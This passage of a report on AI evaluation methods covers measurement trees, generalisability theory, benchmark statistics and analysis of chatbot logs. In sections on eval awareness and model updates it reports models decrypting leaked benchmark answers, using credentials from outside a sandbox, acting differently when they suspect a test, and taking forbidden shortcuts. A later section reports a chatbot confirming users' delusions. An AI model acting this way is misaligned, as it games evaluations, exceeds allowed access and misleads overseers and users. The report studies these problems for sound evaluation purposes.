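| **Model testing** (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
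| **Root** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Red teaming determines the root score for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and model testing for Meal Planner.

### Maximum, mean and median

The choice of function at the root makes a large difference to the scores.

| Function at the root | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (used by NIST) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
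| Median | 2.36 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

Taking the maximum is the cautious choice because good results in other kinds of test can't cancel a serious failure in one. A mean would have lowered the Meal Planner application's score from 6.30 to 4.16, and a reader who saw only the 4.16 might not suspect a serious failure.

But the 6.30 is based on a handful of scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, and *Branching Out* warns that the high scores behind it come from small samples. The much lower scores from attackers and ordinary users have no effect on the root. Taking the maximum also tends to select a score that chance has pushed up. If an application's true score were 3 in all three kinds of test, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum would average about 3.8. The smallest test usually has the largest error, so it will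 often determine the root.

Taking the maximum also creates an odd incentive. The developer of the Meal Planner application could lower its score from 6.30 to 3.39 by fixing its answers to the scripted prompts, which NIST has published, without making it any safer for people who ask ordinary cooking questions. Nothing else the developer did would lower the score. *Branching Out* suggests that measurement trees may reduce this kind of gaming because they are transparent and include evidence from real users. That is plausible only if readers look at the lower levels of the tree as well as the root.

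For TV Spoilers, the result depends on a function two levels further down. The field testers' five question scores were 5.00 for unhelpful, 5.00 for incomplete, 5.00 for dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccurate and 0.0 for unsafe, which in this scenario means revealing spoilers. The median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the mean, the field testing score would be

(3.58 + 3.33) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.46

This is below the red teaming score of 3.55, so red teaming would determine the root, which would fall from 4.29 to 3.55. With the mean, the developer would also conclude that the application's worst problem is that attackers can get past its guardrail, whereas with the median it is that ordinary users find the application unsatisfying. Schwartz and colleagues had used a mean at this step in their example of a CoRIx tree in the ARIA design document.

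A median makes sense for combining several people's answers to one question, because a single careless answer can't move it much. It makes less sense for combining answers to different questions, where an unusual score may be the most important one. In TV Spoilers, the 0.0 for spoilers had no influence on the median, even though spoilers were the failure the scenario was designed to test.

Even within one question, a median can miss a harm that affects fewer than half the testers. If two of five testers strongly agree that the application revealed a spoiler and the other three strongly disagree, the median risk is 0 and the mean is 4. For a question about dangerous drug combinations, the pharmacy should therefore use the mean or count the dangerous answers.

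### Equal weights that aren't equal

The pilot trees weight all the children of a node equally, so the more questions a branch has, the less each one counts. In the Meal Planner red teaming, the annotators' score combines eight questions and the red teamers' score combines two. Each score makes up half of the red teaming result, so each annotator question has a weight of 1/16 and each red teamer question has a weight of 1/4.

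One of the two questions for red teamers was how many of their attacks succeeded. Different people count successes in different ways, yet this question has four times the weight of the trained annotators' judgement about whether the application broke its guardrail, which is the one thing red teaming was meant to test. If the application had failed completely on the guardrail, scoring 10 instead of 4.24, the red teaming score would have risen only from 3.39 to 3.75, and the overall score would have stayed at 6.30.

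The guardrail question also has the same weight as the question about unnatural dialogue, so a recipe that could kill someone with a nut allergy affects the score no more than unnatural dialogue does. None of the questions with published scores is about how bad the consequences would be, so the pilot's root score is closer to an average of complaints about an application than to a measure of the harm it might do.

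NIST plans to explore weighting the questions. According to GovCIO Media & Research, future versions will let agencies or industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerances. A hospital kitchen could give allergies ten times the weight of writing style, while a recipe website might give style more weight. This would make the value judgements explicit, but two organisations using different weights would get different scores for the same application even if they agreed about everything it did. A reader could compare the two results only by looking at the scores for each question or by recalculating both with the same weights.

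### Where annotators and testers disagree

In red teaming and field testing, annotators and testers assessed the same kinds of conversation, and the annotators' risk score was higher in five of the six comparisons. In Pathfinder field testing, for example, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the testers' was 1.67.

TV Spoilers field testing was the exception, with scores of 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from testers. NIST may have converted the questionnaire answers to the 0–10 scale in the simplest way, which would fit all five scores. If so, the typical tester gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction but strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers. The annotators gave a guardrail risk of 3.26 for the same scenario. Both groups could be right, because annotators also record a violation when an application withholds information it should have given.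 An application that avoids spoilers by saying very little would produce this pattern.

*Branching Out* offers three possible explanations for the largest gap, between the annotators' score of 6.30 for Meal Planner in model testing and the field testers' score of 2.03. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted. The application may respond poorly to automated prompts sent one at a time. Or the scripted prompts may be a poor imitation of how people plan meals.

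Annotators also rated the field testing conversations, and the published scores help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Annotators answered the same five questions in both kinds of test, including whether the application operated as claimed and whether it broke its guardrail. Their average risk score on these five was 6.30 for the scripted conversations and 2.84 for the field tests. On whether the application operated as claimed, the scores were 9.00 and 1.88. Most of the gap remains when annotators judge both sets, which is evidence against the idea that it arose mainly because users missed problems. The application seems to have done much worse with the scripts, though the samples are too small to be sure.

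NIST could show ordinary users the application's replies to the scripted prompts. If they also rated the replies badly, that would mean users can spot these problems. To separate the other two explanations, testers could work the same requests into a normal conversation. If the application then handled them well, the bad replies would have come from how the script delivered the prompts. If it still failed, testers could find out whether real users ever make such requests.

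Some of the annotators' scores need checking before anyone interprets them. The risk score for low-value information in field testing was 7.41 for Pathfinder and 7.42 for the other two applications, and in red teaming it was 4.69 for all three. Such similar scores are unlikely to be chance, because the applications do different tasks. The pilot produced only 65 annotations in this category, so the scores may reflect how NIST processed sparse data more than what the applications wrote. They also affect scores higher in the tree. Without that one question, the annotators' field testing score for TV Spoilers falls from 3.58 to 2.95 and the root score from 4.29 to 3.97. The problem can be noticed only because the tree shows the scores beneath the root.

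Averaging annotators' and testers' scores also hides failures that testers don't notice. A medical chatbot with a risk score of 8 from annotators and 0 from testers averages 4, the same as one that gets a 4 from both groups. CoRIx can't currently identify these unnoticed failures because it summarises each group's answers before combining them, without keeping a record of which answers belong to the same conversation.

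### One score or a profile

NIST originally planned to report several scores instead of one. The example tree in the design document had one more level, with a node each for validity and reliability, safety, fairness, and accessibility. The summary function at the root listed these four scores, which readers could view together on a radar chart. Schwartz and colleagues argued that a single overall score can let strengths in one area obscure weaknesses in an unrelated one.

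The workshop slides contain an invented profile of this kind, with risks on a scale from 0 to 1. The application scores 0.838 for fairness, 0.6 for accessibility, 0.35 for safety and 0.333 for validity and reliability. The mean is 0.53, which looks moderate even though the application may treat some groups very badly. The maximum, 0.838, shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem as fairness.

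Averages can also mislead when the scores all measure the same thing. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an imaginary agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If three quarters of its work consists of the first task, its average success rate is 35%. A company that needed only the second task might reject the agent because of that average.

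The main argument for a single score is that someone has to make a decision. A buyer who receives 27 separate question scores, the number in the Meal Planner tree, has to weigh them somehow and may weigh them differently for a product they already like. Sellers can advertise whichever score is most flattering. If evaluators publish a formula before testing begins, everyone can see and dispute the weights, and the same weights apply to every product. A single score also makes it easier to notice when a new version of an application is worse.

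These advantages depend on fixing the formula in advance, because an evaluator who can choose between a mean and a median after seeing the results can partly choose the score. The advantages also depend on knowing how precise the score is, and the pilot scores have no margins of error. Milletarì and Kundu show how to carry uncertainty up through several levels of averages, but CoRIx also uses medians and a maximum, which need other methods. *Branching Out* mentions bootstrapping, in which analysts recalculate the tree many times from random resamples of the data and see how much the root varies.

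For now, NIST says people must not use the pilot scores to rank applications. The scores don't account for uncertainty, and each of the three published trees combines a different application with a different task, so nobody can tell whether Meal Planner's 6.30 reflects a worse application or a harder test. The order also depends on the formula. Meal Planner's root score is higher than TV Spoilers' with the maximum or the mean, but lower with the median. Even if the tasks had been the same, the rule in *Branching Out* would not put the trees in order, because Pathfinder has the lowest root score but its field testers rated it as less accurate than the TV Spoilers testers rated theirs.

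Treating a particular CoRIx score as a pass mark would also be a mistake. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed to test applications for oversight, reporting or certification.

A profile is the better choice while these problems remain, and it would still be useful to developers if NIST solved them. A developer can do little with a score of 4.29 but can act on a finding that users consider the answers incomplete. When a buyer needs a single number, evaluators could publish it with the whole tree and recalculate it with a few other reasonable functions. For TV Spoilers, they could report that the risk score is 4.29, that it falls to 3.55 if they average the field testers' question scores, and that neither figure accounts for sampling error. If a small change of formula would reverse the buyer's choice between two products, the buyer should look at the scores lower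 down the tree or ask for more tests.

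## Whether a result would repeat and hold elsewhere

If NIST repeated the Meal Planner test next month with new testers, annotators and prompts, the application would almost certainly not score 6.30 again. It might score 5.9 or 3.1, and the CoRIx scores have no margins of error to show which is more likely. A buyer who wants to choose between two products or predict what will happen at another site needs to know how much the result depends on the particular people, tasks and day.

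### What can change between two evaluations

Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot twice and gets different failure rates. Any of these could be the reason:

| Source of variation | How it could change the pharmacy's result |
|---|---|
| Model randomness | The chatbot gives a warning on one run and leaves it out on the next, though the question is identical |
| Wording | It answers "Can I take these together?" correctly but reassures someone who writes "took both, that's fine right" |
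| Tester | One tester lists all nine of their medicines and another mentions only two |
| Rater | One pharmacist accepts a vague warning as safe and another doesn't |
| Scenario | The chatbot does well on painkillers and badly on herbal remedies |
| Site | One branch serves students and another serves a retirement village |
| Date | The developer has updated the model since the first test |

Running the same test again shows only a little of how much its result could vary. If a pharmacy sends a chatbot the same 100 questions on two consecutive days and the same pharmacist rates the replies, the scores will differ mainly because of the chatbot's randomness and the pharmacist's inconsistency. The two scores could be almost identical even if another reasonable set of questions would have doubled the failure rate.

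The date of a test can affect the result even when the model stays the same. BrowseComp tests how well models find hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, and that a model can come across them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. As more answers leak, a model tested in December may score higher than it would have in January without being any better at searching.

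### Generalisability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalisability theory for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the examiner and the choice of questions. Researchers first run a generalisability study, in which they collect scores under varied conditions and estimate how much variance comes from each source. They then run a decision study, which uses those variances to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be. The decision study is only a calculation, so they can compare dozens of designs before they recruit anyone.

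Suppose every tester uses every application in every scenario and gives it a risk score each time. Some of the variance in scores comes from real differences between applications, which the evaluator wants to measure. Some comes from interactions, as when an application is riskier in one scenario than its average suggests. The rest comes from differences in how harshly testers score and how hard scenarios are, and from a residual that includes the model's randomness.

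An evaluator who wants to rank applications needs to worry only about relative error, which can change their order. A hard scenario that adds one point to every application's score doesn't matter for this purpose. It does matter if the evaluator compares each score with a pass mark, so absolute error includes it. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives the formulas for ratings by language models. With testers (t) and scenarios (s) in place of prompts and models, they become

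relative error = V(as)/nₛ + V(at)/nₜ + V(res)/(nₛ × nₜ)

absolute error = relative error + V(s)/nₛ + V(t)/nₜ + V(st)/(nₛ × nₜ)

V is the variance from each source, with a for applications and pairs of letters for interactions, and V(res) is the residual. The numbers of scenarios and testers are nₛ and nₜ. Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalisability coefficient = V(a) ÷ [V(a) + relative error]

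dependability coefficient = V(a) ÷ [V(a) + absolute error]

A generalisability coefficient of 0.60 means that if someone repeated the evaluation with new testers and new scenarios, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.60.

### Forty sessions, spent in different ways

In an invented example, the variance is 1.0 between applications, 0.6 for application by scenario, 0.3 for application by tester, and 2.4 for the residual. The evaluator can run 40 sessions with each application. With 40 testers on one scenario, the relative error is 0.6/1 + 0.3/40 + 2.4/40, or about 0.67. With ten testers who each do four scenarios, the error is 0.6/4 + 0.3/10 + 2.4/40, or 0.24.

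| Testers | Scenarios | Sessions per application | Generalisability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.62 |

Moving from one scenario to four raises the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.81 with the same number of sessions. Recruiting 960 more testers for the original scenario raises it only to 0.62, because even a thousand people testing one scenario can't show how an application would do in others.

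More scenarios take more work to write and run. With five applications to compare, each of the ten testers would sit through 20 sessions instead of five, and by the end they might be bored or unusually good at spotting mistakes. The evaluator could instead give each application its own testers, but then a harsh group would make its application look worse, and the variance between testers would also count towards relative error.

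Even 0.81 leaves a lot of uncertainty about how any two applications compare. The 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points either way, while two applications picked at random would typically differ by about 1.1. The design could separate the best from the worst of a large group, but not most applications ranked next to each other.

A pass mark is harder to apply reliably, because an application could fail just because the evaluator chose a hard scenario. Suppose there is also variance of 0.4 between scenarios, 0.5 between testers and 0.2 from the interaction between scenario and tester. The dependability coefficient is then 0.48 for the first design and 0.72 for the second.

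The coefficient also depends on how far the evaluator wants to generalise. If the 40 testers' results only have to hold for the one scenario they did, the application-by-scenario variance becomes part of what the evaluator is measuring and no longer counts as error, so the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.96. Both numbers are correct, but a seller who advertises the 0.96 should say that it applies to a single scenario.

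NIST couldn't estimate these variances from the three published ARIA trees, because each covers a different application in a different scenario.

### Essay marks from people and models

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) used the method on real data in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty students of Mandarin at American colleges each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails for tasks from a national exam. Two trained examiners and seven language models scored all 120 texts. From the variances, Song and colleagues predicted that two raters and two tasks of each type would give a coefficient of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters.

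The models differed more than the examiners in how they ranked the students, though less in average strictness. An exam that decides who gets college credit depends on ranking students correctly.

For the examiners, about 60% of the relative error in this design came from students doing better on some tasks than on others, so a third examiner would have added little. A single examiner could reach 0.8 only if the students did at least four tasks of each type.

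Researchers usually measure agreement between raters on one task at a time, which hides this problem. Measured that way, the coefficient for a single examiner was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. When Song and colleagues accounted for the choice of task, it fell to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails. For a single AI rater, it fell from 0.54 to 0.39 for stories and from 0.65 to 0.29 for emails. An evaluator who reports that an AI judge agrees well with other judges on one scenario may be overlooking the same problem.

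A panel of one examiner and two models gave more reliable scores than a panel of three models. For emails, though, adding a second model to a panel of one examiner and one model made the scores less reliable, because the models then had two thirds of the weight.

All these variances are rough estimates because the study had only 30 students and two examiners. The models are also old and differ in capability, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a panel of current models might well be more consistent. The need to sample several tasks is less likely to depend on the models, since it appeared in the human scores too.

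Repeated runs of one AI judge can be equally misleading. Kishore simulates three models scoring 120 requests for a deadline extension, using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each. The runs agree almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But when the choice of model and wording is counted as a source of error, a single rating has a reliability coefficient of only 0.74. Five runs with the same model and wording raise that to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each give 0.88. These numbers illustrate the method and aren't estimates for any real model.

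Kishore also made the simulated models favour long answers, and none of the reliability and agreement checks detected this bias. A high coefficient, like a high alpha, can hide an error that all the raters share.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

A benchmark's questions are still a sample, even though it has no testers. NIST published two documents on benchmark statistics in early 2026. It released a draft of the first, AI 800-2, in January and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, though they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

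The second document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as it is titled, sets out a statistical model that makes an evaluator's assumptions explicit. NIST's overview, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean.

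The estimates may be nearly the same while their uncertainty differs greatly. If an evaluator asks n questions k times each, then

error variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(n × k)

error variance for generalised accuracy = B/n + W/(n × k)

W is the variance within questions, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. B is the variance between questions, which arises because some questions are harder for the model than others.

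Suppose the pharmacy has 100 questions, and chatbot A always answers the same 90 correctly and the other 10 wrongly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, however often the pharmacy runs the test. But the 100 questions are only a sample of what customers might ask, so the 95% interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%, and only more questions would narrow it. Chatbot B has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each run. For B, asking the same 100 questions ten times would narrow the interval to between 88% and 92%.

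Suppose chatbot C always gets 94 of the questions right, including nine that A gets wrong, but misses five that A gets right. C is certainly better than A on this benchmark, but on similar questions the difference could be anywhere from 3 points in A's favour to 11 in C's. NIST found pairs of real models with significantly different benchmark accuracy but no significant difference in generalised accuracy.

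The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, works for generalised accuracy, but it gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. This is because it includes uncertainty about questions that the evaluator isn't trying to generalise to.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each model's underlying ability and each question's difficulty together. They illustrate it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between runs on the same question from variation between questions. In one comparison, models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Their answers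 to each table question were more consistent from run to run, but the table questions differed more from one another. The two averages don't show this difference in consistency, which matters to a buyer who needs steady answers.

The model can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Different things may be difficult for people and AI models, or the writers' ratings may be poor.

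Estimating generalised accuracy still requires assuming that the benchmark's questions resemble those in the wider population, which they don't if the model has already seen them in training. A NIST programme announced in July 2026 is meant to avoid this by testing leading models on data that developers can't access. Researchers and experts in a field can contribute the data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But keeping a set of pharmacology questions secret would not make them resemble the messages that worried parents type.

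### Settings that nobody sampled

Every formula above assumes that the sampled conditions are representative of the others. An evaluator who tests at a single branch cannot estimate how much branches vary, and the software will produce an interval that leaves this variation out without warning. With two or three branches, the estimate is still imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the average scores of three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

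Sometimes an evaluator can adjust for a known difference. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1% of testers who take up to three medicines and 6% of those who take more. If the second group made up 20% of the testers, the overall rate was 2%. At a branch where 70% of customers take more than three medicines, the expected rate is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%

This works only if the pharmacy tested enough people in both groups, and if people in each group at the new branch would do about as well with the chatbot as the testers did. It can't help with customers who write in Polish if every tester wrote in English. ARIA's pilot has this limitation because it was English-only.

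When a group is missing from the test, the evaluator has to test it or leave it out of the claim. A claim about "customers who wrote in English" is less impressive than one about "customers", but the manager of the other branch can see from it what to test next.

### Updates to the model and changes in its users

An evaluator tests one version of a product, and the developer may replace it before the report comes out. Claude Fable has classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and most biology research tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are no weaker than before. Someone who had measured how often Fable 5.1 turned away harmless questions from biology students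 would still have to repeat the measurement on 5.2.

The product also includes older models that answer requests Fable blocks. Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. A change to either model could alter the answers some users receive, even if Fable stayed the same.

Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and access dates, keeping the raw outputs, and, where feasible, using models with downloadable weights, since the developer can't change a copy the evaluator already has. These records let the next evaluator run the same test on the old and new versions, but they don't make an old result apply to the new one.

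A small rerun may miss a serious change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 2% to 4%, the pharmacy would need about 1,100 conversations with each version. It could use fewer if it sent identical prompts to both versions and examined the prompts on which their answers differed, or if it chose prompts that often led to failures.

Users change too. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers in 2% of relevant conversations, and customers double-check 75% of those answers. Then 0.5% of relevant conversations end with an unchecked dangerous answer. An update halves the rate of dangerous answers, but customers have come to trust the chatbot and now check only 40%. The share of relevant conversations that end with an unchecked dangerous answer rises to 0.6%. A test of the model alone would show a large improvement, and so would a trial with first-time users.

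Repeating the test on new recruits each year would also miss this. The pharmacy would have to bring back some of the same customers, or recruit people with different amounts of experience with the chatbot and compare them. The comparison is quicker, but people who kept using the chatbot may have been more trusting from the start.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises an evaluation. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Much of that fall may be a real improvement,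 but the percentages alone can't show how much.

More test conversations can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the evaluator's conversations, the evaluator will measure a rate of 3.6%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in real use will be 9.6%. Running a million test conversations would make the 3.6% estimate very precise, but it would still be far below the rate in real use.

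Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six handled these situations worse in the tests than in real use.

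Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise heed.

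*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that seems at first to contradict this. The task was designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

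The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also hints at the purpose of the test. A model told that someone is measuring its behaviour can reasonably infer that cheating will count against it. The experiment covered one environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the contrast between versions 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that evaluators can't assume a new model will respond to tests as its predecessor did.

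Developers have begun to measure how often suspicion of being tested arises. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, includes an audit in which an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Another LessWrong post, cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

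Dropping the suspicious transcripts could also mislead, because suspicion of a test is more likely when the temptation to misbehave is blatant. The remaining conversations would be milder ones, in which few models would misbehave anyway. Randomly adding or removing cues that suggest a test, while keeping the temptation the same, gives a fairer estimate of their effect. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely, shows whether that effect matters outside the laboratory.

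### Control against realism

Evaluators make a test repeatable by holding conditions constant, as NIST did with ARIA's proxy scenarios. This makes comparisons fair by removing variation from the results, but use outside the test still varies. For example, customers will still ask about herbal remedies even if the test leaves them out.

Realistic tests reintroduce that variation, so the evaluator needs more sessions. If free conversations with customers have four times the residual variance of scripted ones, the evaluator needs 160 of them to match the precision of 40 scripted ones. Realistic tests are also harder to interpret, because when two branches get different results, the cause may be the customers, the staff, the time of year or a product shortage that week.

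Controlled tests are most useful when the evaluator wants to know which of two versions is better or what caused a failure. A developer who has changed one line of the chatbot's instructions should send the same prompts before and after, because customers' varied requests would hide a small effect. Realism matters most for predicting how much harm will occur at a particular site. It matters even more with models that can detect tests, since a tidy, artificial task may reveal that it is a test.

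A test can have some of both. In the invented example, the ten testers each did four fixed scenarios, which kept the comparison fair while covering more situations than one scenario would. The pharmacy could also switch the chatbot between two versions at random on its live website, if both had passed earlier safety tests. That would combine random assignment with real customers, though the result would still apply only to one pharmacy and one season.

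### Carrying over mechanisms instead of scores

A score transfers to a new setting only if everything that affects it is similar enough there. An explanation of why people got that score may transfer more easily. For example, the percentages from the Oxford trial of medical advice cannot be expected to hold for a newer model. But if the participants did badly partly because they left out important symptoms, a hospital can check whether its own patients do the same and whether its chatbot asks about the symptoms they leave out.

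The linking mechanisms in a Context Brief are suitable for checking whether a result holds elsewhere. Suppose the rail operator finds that recruiters defer to the ranking mainly when they have less than two minutes per application. A hospital that hires nurses with a similar tool can't use the operator's override rate, but it can measure how long its own recruiters spend on each application and then run a small experiment that gives some of them more time. If their decisions don't change, either the mechanism doesn't hold at the hospital or something else outweighs it.

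The hospital can't tell from the mechanism alone how large the effect will be. Several mechanisms may also work against one another. For example, the hospital's recruiters may have less time than the operator's but know much more about the job. The manager still needs to measure the effect locally before deciding, but testing one specific prediction takes a much smaller study than searching for every possible problem.

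The proposed mechanism can also be wrong, because researchers often find an explanation after seeing the result, and a different one might fit equally well. An explanation is much more credible if changing the supposed cause changes the outcome at more than one site. Mechanisms inside a model call for particular caution because they may not hold in the next version. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, responded differently to the same added line. Mechanisms that depend on human habits, such as skimming when busy, will probably hold across many more versions.

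## Evidence from systems already in use

Some harms are too rare, too slow or too indirect to show up in tests before release. A trial will probably miss an injury that affects one user in 10,000, but ten million users would suffer about 1,000 such injuries. A habit such as consulting a chatbot before every difficult decision may take years to form. Some of the people affected never use the system, like a man whose girlfriend leaves him because a chatbot called him a narcissist after hearing only her side. Evaluators can look for such harms in conversation logs, in incident reports and in workplaces where people use AI every day.

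### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

A chatbot's logs record millions of real requests, but they also contain private details, such as people's illnesses and family quarrels. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude without employees reading them.

If the pharmacy used such a tool, a language model would first summarise each conversation without names or other private details, for example as "asks whether a cold remedy is safe with blood pressure tablets". Software would convert each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, group similar summaries, and discard any group that came from too few accounts or conversations. A model would then write a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check would remove groups whose descriptions still contained private details.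 The analyst would see only the groups and their sizes, and might learn that 3% of conversations concern cold remedies and blood pressure.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The method can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and the company removed them.

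Dropping small groups protects privacy but hides rare events. If the pharmacy drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it won't see a dangerous reply that occurred 12 times. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this filter off and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. The privacy safeguards also have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information despite them.

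### Lost judgement and emotional attachment

Analysts can also use logs to count a behaviour they have defined in advance. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each outcome in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

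The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In some of the severe cases, Claude emphatically confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

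These figures mostly measure how a conversation might affect someone. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because users may never tell Claude about later consequences, such as losing a friend over a message.

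Classification errors could also make the figures too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on those that people rated severe. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates.

False alarms distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 450 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.05%.

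OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which contains a similar warning about rare events, estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people. The two percentages differ fivefold because one counts people and the other counts messages. For the same reason, comparing OpenAI's share of users with the share of Claude conversations can't show which chatbot is safer.

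OpenAI also estimates that an update cut undesirable replies in conversations showing emotional reliance by about 80%. The company consulted outside clinicians, but it holds the data, wrote the definitions and measured its own improvement. Anthropic holds the data behind the Claude study too, so outsiders can examine the methods both companies published but can't check the counts against the conversations.

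### Why logs rarely reveal causes

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

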